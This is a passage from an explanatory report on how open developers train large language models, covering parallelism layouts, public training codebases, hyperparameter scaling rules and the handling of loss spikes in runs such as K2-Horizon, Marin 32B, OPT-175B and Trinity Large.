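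The weights, gradients and averages still don't fit on one chip, and chips that share them must constantly exchange data. How long this takes depends on the connection between the chips. K2-Horizon's GPUs are in servers called nodes, with eight in each. A very fast connection called NVLink joins the GPUs inside a node. Each GPU also has a much slower network link to other nodes, which runs at 400 gigabits per second.

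### Ways of dividing the work

In data parallelism, every GPU holds a complete copy of the model and processes a different part of the batch. The GPUs then average their gradients so that every copy gets the same update. This doesn't reduce the memory each GPU needs, so it stops working once the model no longer fits on one GPU.

Sharded data parallelism removes the duplicates. The first version of Microsoft's ZeRO method divides only the optimizer's averages among the GPUs. The second also divides the gradients, and the full version, ZeRO-3, divides the weights too. PyTorch, the most widely used library for building neural networks, has an equivalent of ZeRO-3 called fully sharded data parallelism (FSDP). Each GPU collects the missing pieces of a layer's weights from the other GPUs before calculating that layer, and discards them afterwards.

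Collecting the weights again for every layer adds only about 50% to the traffic, according to a lecture by the engineer Horace He that *Notes on pretraining parallelisms and failed training runs* summarizes. Plain data parallelism moves twice the model's size in data when it averages the gradients. FSDP moves three times the model's size, because it collects the weights once on the way forward and once on the way back, then sends the gradients only to the GPU responsible for them. A GPU can also fetch the next layer's weights while it works on the current layer. Horace He therefore recommends FSDP as the default until the number of GPUs becomes too large.

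There is a limit because adding GPUs shortens the calculation but not the transfer:

calculation time = 6 × tokens in the batch × active parameters / (speed of one GPU × number of GPUs)

transfer time = bytes to move / network speed of one node

K2-Horizon's largest model has 23.6 billion active parameters and a batch of 33.6 million tokens. If each GPU performs 400 trillion operations per second (a speed assumed for illustration), 1,000 GPUs need about 12 seconds to do the calculation for one batch. The team uses 16-bit numbers for the weights in each pass and 32-bit numbers for the gradients, so the transfers come to 8 bytes per parameter, or about 3 terabytes. This takes a node about 7.6 seconds, however many nodes there are. Beyond roughly 1,600 GPUs, the transfers would take longer than the calculation and delay it. A dense model with 23.6 billion parameters would have only a sixteenth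 as much data to move, so it would not reach that point until about 25,000 GPUs.

Batch size also limits how many GPUs data parallelism can use, since each GPU needs at least one sequence. K2-Horizon's batch has 4,096 sequences, so data parallelism alone could use at most 4,096 GPUs.

Tensor parallelism splits each layer across GPUs. Each GPU holds some rows or columns of a weight matrix and computes part of the result, which reduces the memory it needs for weights and activations. But the GPUs must combine their partial results inside every layer before any can continue. The K2 Team therefore uses tensor parallelism only among the eight GPUs of a node, where the connection is fast enough. Those eight GPUs work on the same sequence, so the maximum number of GPUs that the batch allows rises to 32,768.

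Expert parallelism applies only to mixture-of-experts models. Different GPUs hold different experts, and the program sends each token to the GPUs whose experts the router has chosen, then returns the results. If the router chooses one expert for too many tokens, the other GPUs have to wait for the GPU that holds it.

Pipeline parallelism puts successive layers on different GPUs, like stations on an assembly line. The GPUs exchange data only where one group of layers ends and the next begins, so a slower network is enough. The drawback is that the GPUs with the last layers have nothing to do at the start of a batch, and those with the first layers have nothing to do in the middle, while they wait for gradients to come back. If there are p stages and the program divides the batch into m pieces, a simple schedule leaves each GPU idle for this share of the time:

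idle share = (p − 1) / (m + p − 1)

Context parallelism splits a long sequence across GPUs, which then exchange the attention data that later tokens need from earlier ones. The K2 Team did not need this technique for sequences of 8,000 tokens, but split each sequence four ways when extending the largest model's context to 512,000 tokens.

### Two layouts for similar models

K2-Horizon's largest model and DeepSeek-V3 are both large mixture-of-experts models trained on about 15 trillion tokens, but their developers divided the work among chips differently. The table compares their layouts with that of Trinity Large, a 400B model from the American company Arcee AI.

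| Model | Sequences per batch | Inside a node | Between nodes | Software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K2-Horizon 375B-A23B | 4,096 of 8,000 tokens | 8-way tensor and expert parallelism | Fully sharded data parallelism | xLLM |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15,360 of 4,000 tokens | Expert parallelism | 64-way expert parallelism across eight nodes, 16 pipeline stages, data parallelism with only the optimizer's averages divided | HAI-LLM |
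| Trinity Large | 12,288, later 16,384, of 8,000 tokens | 8-way expert parallelism | Sharded data parallelism in groups of 128 GPUs | Modified TorchTitan |

The K2 Team keeps all traffic between experts inside a node, where links are fastest. It uses no pipeline stages, and *K2-V2* (K2 Team, 2025), the team's report on an earlier 70B dense model, explains why. Tensor parallelism, combined with a related method that divides activations, saved much more memory than a pipeline, and the batch was too small to keep a pipeline busy. The team had expected to drop tensor parallelism first when it moved to chips with more memory, because tensor parallelism causes more traffic than a pipeline.

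The published numbers allow a rough check of that last point. K2-V2's batch had 1,200 sequences, and each group of eight GPUs processed three at once, which implies 400 groups, or 3,200 GPUs. With four pipeline stages, the same GPUs would have formed 100 groups with 12 sequences each. By the formula above, they would have been idle 20% of the time (3/15). Halving the planned batch for the K2-Horizon flagship also made a pipeline less attractive for that model.

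DeepSeek had a larger batch and fewer GPUs. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) says the company trained on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, using software its engineers wrote from scratch. Dividing the GPUs into 16-stage pipelines gives 128 pipelines with 120 sequences each. If they process one sequence at a time, the formula gives an idle share of 15/135, or 11%. DeepSeek reduced this further with a schedule called DualPipe, which also lets GPUs calculate while they exchange tokens between experts. The engineers avoided tensor parallelism, which they thought added a lot of overhead, probably because the H800, a version of Nvidia's H100 for the Chinese market, has slower links inside a node.

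DeepSeek changed its layout again for its next large model. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes removing a limit on how many nodes a token could be sent to and redesigning the parallelism to keep training efficient. A good layout therefore depends on the model, the batch and the network, so a newcomer can't safely copy one from a published report without understanding the reasons for it.

Experienced teams also disagree about FSDP. K2-Horizon uses it between nodes, but Tao and colleagues abandoned it because it was inefficient for mixture-of-experts models. In their old software, GPUs collected the weights of all the experts in a layer for every small piece of the batch, although each token used only a few of them. Their new software leaves the experts in place, sends tokens to them, and adds pipeline stages for the largest models. The engineers tested both versions on one node with eight of Nvidia's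 newer B300 GPUs, adding experts while keeping the work per token nearly constant. The old software slowed down, while the new software kept most of its speed.

The comparison changed several parts of the software at once, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from dropping FSDP. It also doesn't show that the K2 Team chose badly, because a GPU spends a smaller share of its time collecting weights when it processes more tokens per collection, and K2-Horizon already divides its experts among the eight GPUs of each node.

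### How much of a chip's speed a run achieves

Engineers usually measure utilization as model FLOPs utilization, or MFU. It counts only the operations the model itself requires (roughly 6ND) and excludes those spent recomputing activations to save memory.

DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) puts the training time at 2.788 million GPU-hours. Each GPU therefore averaged about 330 trillion useful operations per second, or about a third of the H800's peak speed for 16-bit numbers. This is near the top of the range that Denain and Wu assumed for Chinese developers.

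Low utilization can cancel out the advantage of a mixture-of-experts model. Tao and colleagues illustrate this with an invented case in which such a model needs half as many operations as a dense model to reach the same loss. On inefficient software it still takes 92.5% as long to train, but on good software it takes only 60% as long. The team saw a version of this problem in its own early tests, one of which used a straightforward setup of Megatron-LM, Nvidia's training software. Ai2 had trained several generations of language models by then, and it still got low speeds from a mature public codebase. (Nvidia has since improved the software for such models.)

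### What the main codebases contain

Most of the methods described above are available in at least one public codebase.

| Software | Developer | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Megatron-LM | Nvidia | All the main forms of parallelism, tuned for Nvidia's GPUs |
| DeepSpeed | Begun at Microsoft | ZeRO sharding and pipeline parallelism |
| TorchTitan | PyTorch's developers, mainly at Meta | Combinable forms of parallelism built on PyTorch's own features |
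| MaxText | Google | Training with JAX, Google's alternative to PyTorch |
| Levanter | Begun at Stanford, used by Marin | Training with JAX, with an emphasis on repeatable runs |
| xLLM | Institute of Foundation Models | The system that trained K2-Horizon |
| Olmo-core | Ai2 | The system for the Olmo models, now rebuilt for mixture-of-experts models |
| DeepEP and DualPipe | DeepSeek | A communication library for expert parallelism, and a pipeline schedule |

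Hugging Face's *Ultra-Scale Playbook*, a free online book, explains the same methods to readers who have not used them.

A list of features is a poor guide to what a team can use. A comparison in *TorchTitan* (2024) lists ZeRO-3 sharding as a feature of Megatron-LM. But when the K2 Team set up its training system for K2-V2, it found that Megatron's core library did not yet fully support FSDP, so it didn't use it. The team then extended its own software, which it had used only for later stages of K2-V2, to cover all of K2-Horizon's training.

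DeepSeek has published separate components that other teams can build into their own systems. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) lists public repositories for a file system, performance measurements from the company's own runs, and DualPipe. Ai2's software can use DeepSeek's DeepEP for groups of experts that span several nodes, and Nvidia's software now supports it too.

Publication also allowed other researchers to improve on DeepSeek's work. DualPipe feeds data into the pipeline from both ends, which requires each GPU to store two sets of parameters. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* reports that later work found this two-ended feeding unnecessary and showed how to remove it. DualPipe is better evidence than Marin that outsiders who inspect a public record can correct it, because Marin's own staff found the mistakes it published.

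Some published advice depends on the hardware. The AMD team behind Instella changed the connections between its model's layers so that GPUs could calculate while tokens traveled between experts. Liu and colleagues report that this raised training speed by 12.7%, while test scores in a short trial barely changed (50.38 against 50.33). Tao and colleagues tried other ways of overlapping calculation and communication on Nvidia's B300s and found that the two could slow each other down by more than the overlap saved. They also report several other failures, including an attempt to move activations to the main processor's memory, which failed because the connection was too slow.

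### Training Trinity Large on borrowed code

Arcee's Trinity Large is a good test of how much skill a team can get from a codebase, because Arcee was new to training at this scale. Until 2025 the company customized other developers' models, mostly on 64 GPUs. In July of that year it released its first model trained from scratch, with 4.5 billion parameters, and six months later it released Trinity Large. Lucas Atkins, Arcee's technology chief, told the AI newsletter Interconnects that 13 people at the company worked on the models every day. Arcee says it spent $20 million on four models, including salaries, data and computing.

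Arcee had help with this. DatologyAI prepared all the pre-training data, and Prime Intellect managed the GPU clusters and supplied several of the engineers. One of those engineers, Sirovatka, writes in *Trinity Large & torchtitan* that they trained a very sparse model on an unstable cluster with "a codebase we didn't write", and calls the experience "very pleasant".

TorchTitan handled much of the work of dividing the model among 2,048 B300 GPUs. Atkins called it an excellent base, but said the team had to make "a ton of modifications". For example, no distributed version of Muon, the team's chosen optimizer, was widely available for a run of this size, so they adapted one from another public codebase, according to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*. They chose Muon partly because the developers of Kimi K2 had already used it successfully on a very large model. The team also spent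 about two months deciding on the architecture, and tested its choices on two smaller models before starting the large run. They left out 8-bit training and an additional training objective because too many new techniques at once would have made failures harder to trace.

PyTorch, which TorchTitan is built on, also caused trouble. The B300 was so new that early test versions of PyTorch 2.10 did not fully support it, and later ones ran more slowly. The engineers searched for a good version by repeatedly halving the range of candidates. Sirovatka jokes in the slides about having to tell a meeting that an upgrade had slowed training by 10%. Later in the run, a newer version made training about 5% faster. Anyone can repeat such a search, but they first have to notice that the run is slower than it should be.

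The hardware also failed repeatedly. GPUs had intermittent errors, which new firmware reduced, and the data center took the cluster offline for a couple of days to install fixes. The team kept spare nodes ready, made restarts faster, and set an alarm to go off if no training step finished within three minutes. Sirovatka calls torchFT, a public tool for keeping a run going when some machines fail, "nice in theory".

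The most serious problem was expert collapse, in which the router sends too many tokens to some experts and neglects others. Atkins said the first ten days were bad. Training looked healthy at first, like that of the smaller models, but the experts began to collapse after about a trillion tokens. The absence of loss spikes in Trinity Large therefore applies only to the run that succeeded after these earlier attempts.

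The team suspected the balancing method, which it had taken from DeepSeek. After each step, this method slightly raises the routing score of every underused expert and lowers that of every overused one, always by the same amount. The scores can therefore never settle, and keep jumping above and below the right value. The team made the change depend on the size of the imbalance:

change = 0.0005 × tanh(2 × (average load − expert's load) / average load)

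The tanh function limits large changes to 0.0005 and lets small ones shrink toward zero. The program also averages recent changes to reduce noise. The team also tried other ways to stabilize this run, so nobody can tell from it how much the new method helped. Others can now copy the formula, but DeepSeek's published method had not been enough for a model that uses only four of 256 experts per token. The problem had not appeared in the two smaller models.

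Borrowed code can also have harmful defaults. By default, TorchTitan splits a long document across consecutive training sequences, so one document can dominate part of a batch. Before the final phase of training, the team changed the code to draw pieces at random from thousands of documents. Step-to-step variation in the loss then fell by a factor of 2.4, though the data mix changed at the same time.

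Trinity Large also appears to have used its chips inefficiently. With 13 billion active parameters and 17 trillion tokens, it took about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a fifth as much as the first Apertus 70B. Sirovatka says the run lasted one month, which implies about 250 trillion useful operations per second for each GPU, or roughly a tenth of the B300's peak speed for 16-bit numbers. DeepSeek achieved about a third of peak speed on the H800. The comparison is rough, because the month is a rounded figure and Trinity is an unusually sparse model trained on hardware that few people had used before. But it suggests that Arcee used extra computer time to make up for some of its lack of experience and mature software, which a team with a larger budget could also do.

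Arcee's case is therefore stronger evidence than the K2 and Marin projects that a competent team can work from the public record. However, Arcee relied on specialists at other companies, and its own staff had spent years on post-training, so the case does not show that people without such help or experience could have diagnosed the collapsing experts.

### What outsiders still lack

Much of the knowledge needed to run a cluster is public but scattered. *Operating Multi-Node Full Fine-Tuning on NVIDIA B300* (2026), a field report on runs of up to 16 GPUs, combines well-known methods into a procedure and adds measurements that are hard to find elsewhere. For instance, it recommends judging what a GPU is doing from its power consumption instead of its reported utilization (a separate measure from MFU). This is sensible because a GPU waiting for data from another can show full utilization.

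*K2-Horizon* documents the routine on a much larger cluster. The program saves a checkpoint about every 250 steps, and a tool the team built restarts failed jobs from the latest valid one. The team treats these restarts as normal. The largest model's run restarted 30 times in 57,000 steps during mid-training, which was its calmer period. Each restart repeats at most 250 steps, so restarts added no more than 13% to the work, and probably about half that.

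Restarting the whole job after every failure becomes impractical on the largest clusters. If each GPU fails once every five years on average, a cluster of 2,048 has a failure about every 21 hours, but a cluster of 100,000 has one every 26 minutes. If every failure stopped all the GPUs for ten minutes, the larger cluster would lose more than a third of its time, even before repeating any lost steps. The software must therefore let the working machines continue without the broken ones. Companies have published some of this work. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) concerns a form of sharded data parallelism in which several groups of GPUs each hold a full copy of the model. But few outsiders have a cluster they could use to test such methods, and the public systems described here ran on far fewer chips.

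The leading companies also keep most of their kernels private. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on a GPU, and a good one uses a particular chip efficiently. DeepSeek's communication kernels are a partial exception. The unnamed source in *Notes on pretraining parallelisms and failed training runs* said that even Nvidia took a long time to optimize kernels for its Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B300. Outsiders benefit from what Nvidia publishes, but they have to wait for it.

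These gaps matter less to a team that only wants to follow the frontier. At Ai2, Tao and colleagues trained test models of up to 1.2 trillion parameters on 512 B300s, at 858 trillion useful operations per second per GPU with 8-bit numbers. If 2,048 such GPUs ran at that speed for 90 days, they would perform about 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is two-thirds of the estimate for GPT-4 and more than DeepSeek V4 Pro's pre-training required. This estimate is optimistic, because the test used only a quarter as many GPUs and real runs lose time to failures. But even at half the speed, a run on a cluster the size of Arcee's would exceed the training compute of Apertus 70B, and its operators would not have to solve the problems that arise with 100,000 chips.

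## Setting hyperparameters and keeping a run stable

Once the software works, a team still has to choose the learning rate, batch size and other hyperparameters, and then respond when the training loss becomes unstable. Developers tune small models first, then use scaling rules to choose settings for the large one. Several open projects have published their rules and records of what went wrong during training.

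### From small models to large ones

A learning rate that suits a small model is usually too high for a large one. The K2 Team trained dense models of several sizes at several learning rates each, with the same number of tokens per parameter. According to *K2-Horizon*, the best rate fell roughly with the square root of the model's size:

learning rate ∝ N^(−1/2)

Here N is the number of active parameters, leaving out the tables that convert tokens into vectors and back. A model four times as large therefore needs half the learning rate. The smallest K2-Horizon model has 0.88 billion such parameters and used a rate of 8 × 10⁻⁴. For the 32B model, which has 32.2 billion, the rule gives

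8 × 10⁻⁴ × √(0.88 / 32.2) ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻⁴

The team used 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, and its other four models lie about as close to the rule.

Because the rule came from dense models, the team also tested small mixture-of-experts models with 4 to 128 experts, two of them active. The best rate showed no consistent trend as the number of experts grew, so the team kept a common starting rate. However, the results were noisy, and these models had only six layers.

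The K2 models use AdamW, a version of the Adam optimizer that also shrinks every weight slightly at each step. This shrinkage, called weight decay, makes the influence of earlier updates fade. The team measures how quickly it fades as a fraction of the whole run:

timescale = 1 / (learning rate × weight decay × steps)

The 32B model had a weight decay of 0.06 and trained for 1.1 million steps:

1 / (1.5 × 10⁻⁴ × 0.06 × 1,100,000) = 1 / 9.9 ≈ 0.10

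An update therefore loses about two-thirds of its influence over a tenth of the run. A team that changes the learning rate or the length of the run can adjust the weight decay to keep the timescale on target. The target falls with the square root of the number of tokens per parameter. The 3.7B model was trained on as much text as the 32B model, so it had about 8.5 times as many tokens per parameter, and its timescale was 0.038.

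Four of the six models follow this second rule closely, but the flagship does not. Its published settings give a timescale of about 0.22, roughly twice what the rule implies. The team explains in general terms that it combined the small experiments with each model's budget and practical constraints. A reader can copy the flagship's weight decay of 0.073 but can't derive it from the rule.

The evidence for the flagship's batch size is also weaker than the evidence for the learning-rate rule. The team first planned batches of 67 million tokens, close to DeepSeek-V3's 63 million. It tested this plan on three models with the flagship's 61 layers but at most an eighth of its width, reducing the batch in proportion to the square root of the number of training tokens. Halving these reduced batches lowered the final training loss by 2.7%, 5.1% and 3.4%. On separate validation text, however, two of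 the models improved by only 1.1% and 0.4%, and the third got 0.1% worse. Based on these results, the team chose the smaller batch of 34 million tokens for the flagship.

The best setting in a small experiment can also be wrong for a larger run. Before training its earlier 70B model, the team compared learning-rate schedules on a model with 257 million parameters. *K2-V2* reports that lowering the rate to zero gave a slightly better loss (2.815) than stopping at a tenth of the peak (2.845). In the 70B run, the overall size of the weights stopped changing once the rate fell below 1% of its peak. The team suspected that the updates had become too small for the number format, so it held the rate at 1% of the peak instead. It had also raised the batch size from the 1,136 sequences it had calculated from its scaling law to 1,200, to suit the number of chips.

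### What a loss spike is

A loss spike is a sudden jump in an otherwise falling loss curve. The K2 Team detects one by comparing the current loss with its recent history:

z = (loss − recent median) / (1.4826 × median absolute deviation)

The median absolute deviation is the median distance between the loss and its median over the last 1% of the planned run. The factor 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation. A spike starts when z rises above 5 and ends once z has stayed below 2 for three steps.

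Many loss spikes are harmless. While the K2-Horizon flagship was training, its loss once rose from 0.89 to 1.07 for a single step, about 15 times its usual fluctuation, and training continued unaffected. In another spike, the loss climbed from about 0.9 to 5.4, stayed above 2 for 151 steps, and had not recovered when the team abandoned that stretch of training. The team had learned from K2-V2 that wide spikes sometimes lower a model's test scores later, so it rolls back mainly for those.

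Researchers suspect several causes of instability. A high learning rate makes each update larger, so a bad update does more damage. Adam can make this worse because it divides each update by a running average of recent gradient sizes. When the gradients suddenly grow, the updates are too large until the average catches up. Researchers also suspect growing scores inside the model and unusual batches of text.

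None of these explains every spike. *LLM-jp* (2024), a report on a Japanese project for fully open models, says the mechanism is not fully understood and that spikes are usually handled by trial and error. Newer work includes *EnergyCal* (2026), which proposes a correction for spikes in sparse mixture-of-experts models trained with optimizers similar to Muon.

### The published remedies

The simplest remedy is gradient clipping, which shortens any gradient above a chosen length:

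gradient = gradient × min(1, threshold / length of gradient)

The K2 Team used the common clipping threshold of 1.0, which clipped gradients on about 1.5% of the flagship's steps in the first phase of pre-training and 0.5% in the second. The right threshold depends on the usual size of a run's gradients. Marin's 32B run usually had gradient norms of about 0.2, so a threshold of 1.0 let through some gradients five times their usual size. *ZClip* (2025) describes a method that adapts the threshold to recent gradients, but its main tests used a 1B model, far smaller than the models discussed here.

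Two other remedies limit the scores inside attention layers. An attention layer calculates a query vector for each token and a key vector for each token it can refer to. The product of a query and a key is a score that determines how much one token draws on the other. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) describes how the highest score can grow steadily during training until the model attends to very few tokens and the gradients spike.

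QK-norm prevents this by rescaling every query and key to a standard length before multiplying them. If the vectors have d numbers each, the score can't exceed √d, or about 11 for the 128 numbers in a typical attention head (one of the parallel units in a layer). Many models then multiply the rescaled vectors by learned factors, which removes the limit. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) found in *OPEN-1B* that these factors could make attention collapse onto a few tokens, so they left the factors out. Olmo 2 and Qwen3 keep them, so a newcomer who reads only that a model "uses QK-norm" doesn't know which version to build.

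The developers of Kimi K2 introduced QK-clip for training with Muon. It shrinks the weights that produce a head's queries and keys only when the head's highest attention score exceeds 100. If the score were 400, QK-clip would reduce their combined effect to a quarter. The threshold of 100 isn't a general safety limit. *MUON-RT Reusing the Teacher's Trajectory for Momentum-Free Muon for LLM Self-Distillation* (2026) reports a highest score of about 4,800 in a finished 7B Qwen model, and that score barely changed during further training. QK-clip also doesn't make every learning rate safe. In a small test in *Musec* (2026), Muon diverged at the highest learning rate both with and without it.

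The z-loss acts on the scores at the model's output. Adding the same amount to every output score leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged, so the ordinary loss does nothing to stop the scores from drifting together. The z-loss adds a penalty when they do:

penalty = 0.0001 × (log of the sum of exp(score) over all tokens)²

Marin also trained its 32B model with the penalty that had fixed its 8B side experiment, but the 32B run still had severe spikes, so the two runs evidently had different problems.

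The K2 Team developed grouped RMSNorm, which changes the layers that rescale each token's vector. Ordinary RMSNorm divides all d numbers in the vector by their root mean square. If one number is much larger than the rest, it can still be as large as √d after rescaling, which is about 72 for the 32B model's width of 5,120. Splitting the vector into four groups and rescaling each one separately halves this limit to about 36. *K2-Horizon* reports that the method made training substantially more stable, but the team's main runs are not clear evidence either way. The flagship did not use groups and needed the most frequent rollbacks. However, the 7B model was also unstable with four groups, and the 0.9B model trained stably without groups.

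Teams can also change the data. Google's engineers noticed that spikes in PaLM, a 540B model from 2022, seemed to coincide with particular batches. According to HITY Workshop's *HITY Protocol*, they restarted training from before the batch in question. This method is called data skipping when the restarted run leaves that batch out. While preparing the data for OPT-175B, Meta's engineers dropped parts of a public text collection that had caused gradient spikes in tests with a 1.3B model.

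The last resort is a rollback to an earlier checkpoint. It discards work but can rescue a run whose loss would not have recovered.

### OPT-175B: watching the curves

Meta trained OPT-175B as a counterpart to OpenAI's GPT-3 and released the engineers' logbook with it. *opt 175b*, a reference page on Glenn K. Lockwood's website, describes the logbook as 114 pages of notes by the engineers on call between November 2021 and January 2022. The page estimates that the run made progress only 52% to 59% of the time. Hardware caused much of the trouble. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) reports at least 35 manual restarts and more than 100 replaced machines on a cluster of 992 GPUs.

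The loss also diverged repeatedly, and the engineers usually responded by going back to an earlier checkpoint and lowering the learning rate. Early in the run, they tightened gradient clipping from 1.0 to 0.3. They briefly replaced AdamW with a simpler optimizer, but progress soon stalled and they switched back. According to *Infrastructure and platforms for training*, the team spent much of the day watching the curves and made these decisions as the run went on.

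Some of the trouble may have come from the initial settings. Meta's 66B model used a learning rate of 0.8 × 10⁻⁴, while the 175B model started with a higher peak of 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ and the same batch size. Scaling the 66B model's rate by the K2 Team's rule would give the 175B model only about 0.5 × 10⁻⁴. The rule comes from newer models with a different design, but this result is consistent with the Meta engineers' finding that a lower rate helped.

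Zhang and colleagues also explain how they judged where to restart. The run used a 16-bit number format that can't hold very small gradients, so the program multiplied the loss by a scaling factor and reduced that factor whenever the numbers became too large. The engineers looked for a checkpoint where the factor was still at least 1 and after which the outputs of the last layer shrank instead of growing without limit. K2-Horizon uses a 16-bit format with a much wider range, which normally makes the scaling factor unnecessary, so the first criterion no longer applies.

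Other groups published similar records. *ML Engineering* (2024) lists logbooks for BLOOM, GLM-130B and IDEFICS-80B, and calls such logs one of the best sources for learning to handle instability.

### Marin 32B: a change of architecture after failed fixes

Marin gave its 32B model the Llama design that had worked at 8B, without QK-norm. Training went roughly as expected for about 70,000 steps, though with many more spikes than before. Because the run was public, outsiders could comment on it, and some told the team it was doomed while others thought the spikes looked acceptable. The team believed that spikes did little harm if the model recovered quickly, but it still tried several fixes, which Marin describes in its retrospective.

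| Step | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 56,400 | Tighter gradient clipping, from 1.0 to 0.2 | Spikes continued |
| 72,200 | A limit on the size of AdamW's updates, two standard deviations above the recent average | Spikes continued, perhaps less severely |
| Before 80,000 | Skipping any update above a similar limit | Spikes continued |
| 80,000 | Rebuilding the optimizer's stored averages | Stable for a few thousand steps, then new spikes |
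| 80,000 | Muon instead of AdamW | Loss eventually began to rise |
| 80,000 | QK-norm | Spikes disappeared |

According to the log, the team accidentally switched off the limit on updates for several thousand steps between 74,000 and 80,000, which may have contributed to the worst instability.

To add QK-norm, the team switched to the Qwen3 version of the architecture but kept the weights from step 80,000. The loss jumped at first because the attention layers had to adapt, and recovered after about 10 billion tokens, or roughly 300 steps. The run then continued for another 112,000 steps without the earlier trouble. Because the team kept the weights, it didn't have to repeat the first 2.7 trillion tokens of training.

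This shows that QK-norm was enough to rescue the run, but it may not have been necessary. Marin's peak learning rate was 7 × 10⁻⁴, nearly five times that of K2-Horizon's 32B model, with a batch only 1.7 times as large. When Marin tripled the batch of its 8B model, it raised the learning rate by a factor of √3. By that rule, the larger batch would justify a rate only 1.3 times as high. Meta's engineers had lowered the learning rate, but none of the fixes in the retrospective lowers AdamW's. Marin acknowledges that Meta apparently trained much larger Llama 3 models without QK-norm, and that better settings might have been enough.

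Reports from the Olmo team and Google DeepMind had already recommended QK-norm, the change that ended the instability. Marin had considered it before the run but decided against it because its 8B model and a trial run at 70B had been stable. The team later put that decision down to "some hubris".

### K2-Horizon's flagship: forty rollbacks

The K2 Team pre-trained its flagship in two phases of 210,000 and 240,000 steps, with different data mixes. The table compares these phases with the team's other runs. A rollback here means going back more than 250 steps, the usual distance between checkpoints. Discarded branches are training that the team abandoned when it resumed from a checkpoint.

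| Run | Rollbacks | Rollbacks per 100,000 steps | Spikes in the final run | Spikes on discarded branches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9B | 3 | 0.5 | 65 | 2 |
| 3.7B | 1 | 0.1 | 225 | 1 |
| 7B | 43 | 3.9 | 403 | 106 |
| 32B | 13 | 1.2 | 100 | 5 |
| 36B-A4B | 5 | 0.5 | 30 | 3 |
| 375B-A23B, phase 1 | 29 | 13.8 | 83 | 184 |
| 375B-A23B, phase 2 | 11 | 4.6 | 71 | 38 |

The number of spikes alone is a poor measure of how much trouble a run is in, since the 3.7B model had 225 spikes and needed one rollback. Model size doesn't explain the differences either. The 7B and 32B models trained on the same batches in the same order, yet the 7B model needed more than three times as many rollbacks. Because both models saw the same text, bad text alone is unlikely to have caused the 7B model's problems.

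In the flagship's first phase, 69% of the spikes were on discarded branches and so never affected the finished model. This figure overstates the number of separate problems, because *K2-Horizon* counts a spike again each time a new attempt fails at the same steps.

The worst stretch began near step 199,555, when the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. The run resumed from the checkpoint at step 199,500, but the loss soon spiked again. Of ten attempts from that checkpoint, six reached step 199,538, and five of those spiked within a few steps. Rolling back to step 196,000 got the run past this point.

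New spikes then appeared near steps 199,860, 199,900 and 200,520. At the last of these, the run resumed from the checkpoint at step 200,500 more than forty times. It got past that point only after engineers rolled it back to step 200,000, which the automatic monitor does not do on its own.

The later checkpoints were probably already close to instability. The attempt from step 196,000 presumably processed the same text around step 199,540, but with slightly different weights. If so, the text was at most part of the cause, and skipping a batch might also have worked.

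Training was more stable in phase 2, but readers can't tell why from the log. At the start of the phase, the team changed the data mix, discarded the optimizer's stored averages and warmed up the learning rate again. Any of these changes could have helped, and so could the fact that the model had already trained for longer.

### What other teams can take from the logs

Teams can fairly easily describe the symptoms of an unstable run to others. The Marin team noticed that unusually large updates came before its gradient spikes, and Meta's engineers learned to watch the outputs of the last layer. But a symptom may give very little warning. In the K2-Horizon flagship run, larger gradients raised the odds of a spike only during the ten steps before it, and the team suspects that even these larger gradients may already be part of the spike.

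Problems can also occur without showing up in the loss curve. Early in mid-training, the 3.7B model's scores on tests of general knowledge and mathematics fell by about 28 and 15 percentage points without any spike in the loss. Both had recovered by the next checkpoint the team tested. A newcomer who saw the drop might have rolled back the run unnecessarily.

Lessons from one run can be wrong for the next, even within the same team. *K2-V2* advises readers to expect instability early, because the vast majority of that run's spikes came in the first 40% of training. K2-Horizon's 32B model had only 52% of its spikes in that period. The team suspects this was due to its new schedule, which kept the learning rate at its peak throughout pre-training. The 0.9B model, whose learning rate declined as in K2-V2, had 91% of its spikes in the first 40%.

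Loss thresholds are easy to copy but also easy to misuse. The flagship's monitor checks the recent loss every 30 minutes and triggers a rollback if ten consecutive steps are all above 0.97 and at least one is above 1.2. A more sensitive test sends an alert if five consecutive steps are all above 0.95 and one exceeds 0.99. These numbers suit the end of phase 1, when the loss averaged 0.88. In phase 2, which used different text, the normal loss was still about 1.01 after 50,000 steps, so the same alert would have gone off almost constantly. Marin's 129B model finished with a loss of about 2.25, so both tests would have fired throughout its run. The team warns that the thresholds need retuning whenever the loss range shifts. Its z-score transfers better between runs because it adjusts to each run's loss level and noise.

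The reasons for a team's decisions are the hardest thing to recover from a training log. The K2 Team's log records that it went back 3,500 steps from the first checkpoint that kept failing and 500 from the second, but a reader can't work out from those distances alone how far to go back next time. A team without that judgment could follow a crude rule of doubling the distance after each failure. If it started at 250 steps, its fifth attempt would go back 4,000, nearly as far as the flagship's deepest rollback. The five attempts together would repeat 7,750 steps, or 1.7% of the flagship's pre-training. That is manageable if it happens occasionally, but the repeated training would add up if many of the forty rollbacks needed all five attempts.

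Better records could let outsiders investigate such decisions. Donaghy and colleagues trained their 1.6B model with software that fixes the order of every calculation, and saved a checkpoint every 100 steps. Anyone can replay a step on an ordinary computer and get exactly the same result, so a student could rerun the steps before a problem and test different responses to it. Doing this for a model the size of K2-Horizon's flagship would still require a large cluster.

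## What is published about post-training and reinforcement learning

Since OpenAI released its o1 models in 2024, reinforcement learning has become a central part of post-training. Outsiders can now read how the methods work and run public code for them, but they have much less access to the tasks used to train the strongest models and to the programs that score the results.

### Examples, preferences and rewards

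Supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss as pre-training, but on worked examples. It takes little compute by comparison. The K2-Horizon flagship's final round covered 330 billion tokens, so the usual estimate gives

6 × 23.6 billion × 330 billion ≈ 4.7 × 10²² FLOP

or about 2% of its pre-training. The K2 Team first used all the agent sessions it had generated for this round, including failed ones. It then repeated only the successful ones while lowering the learning rate.

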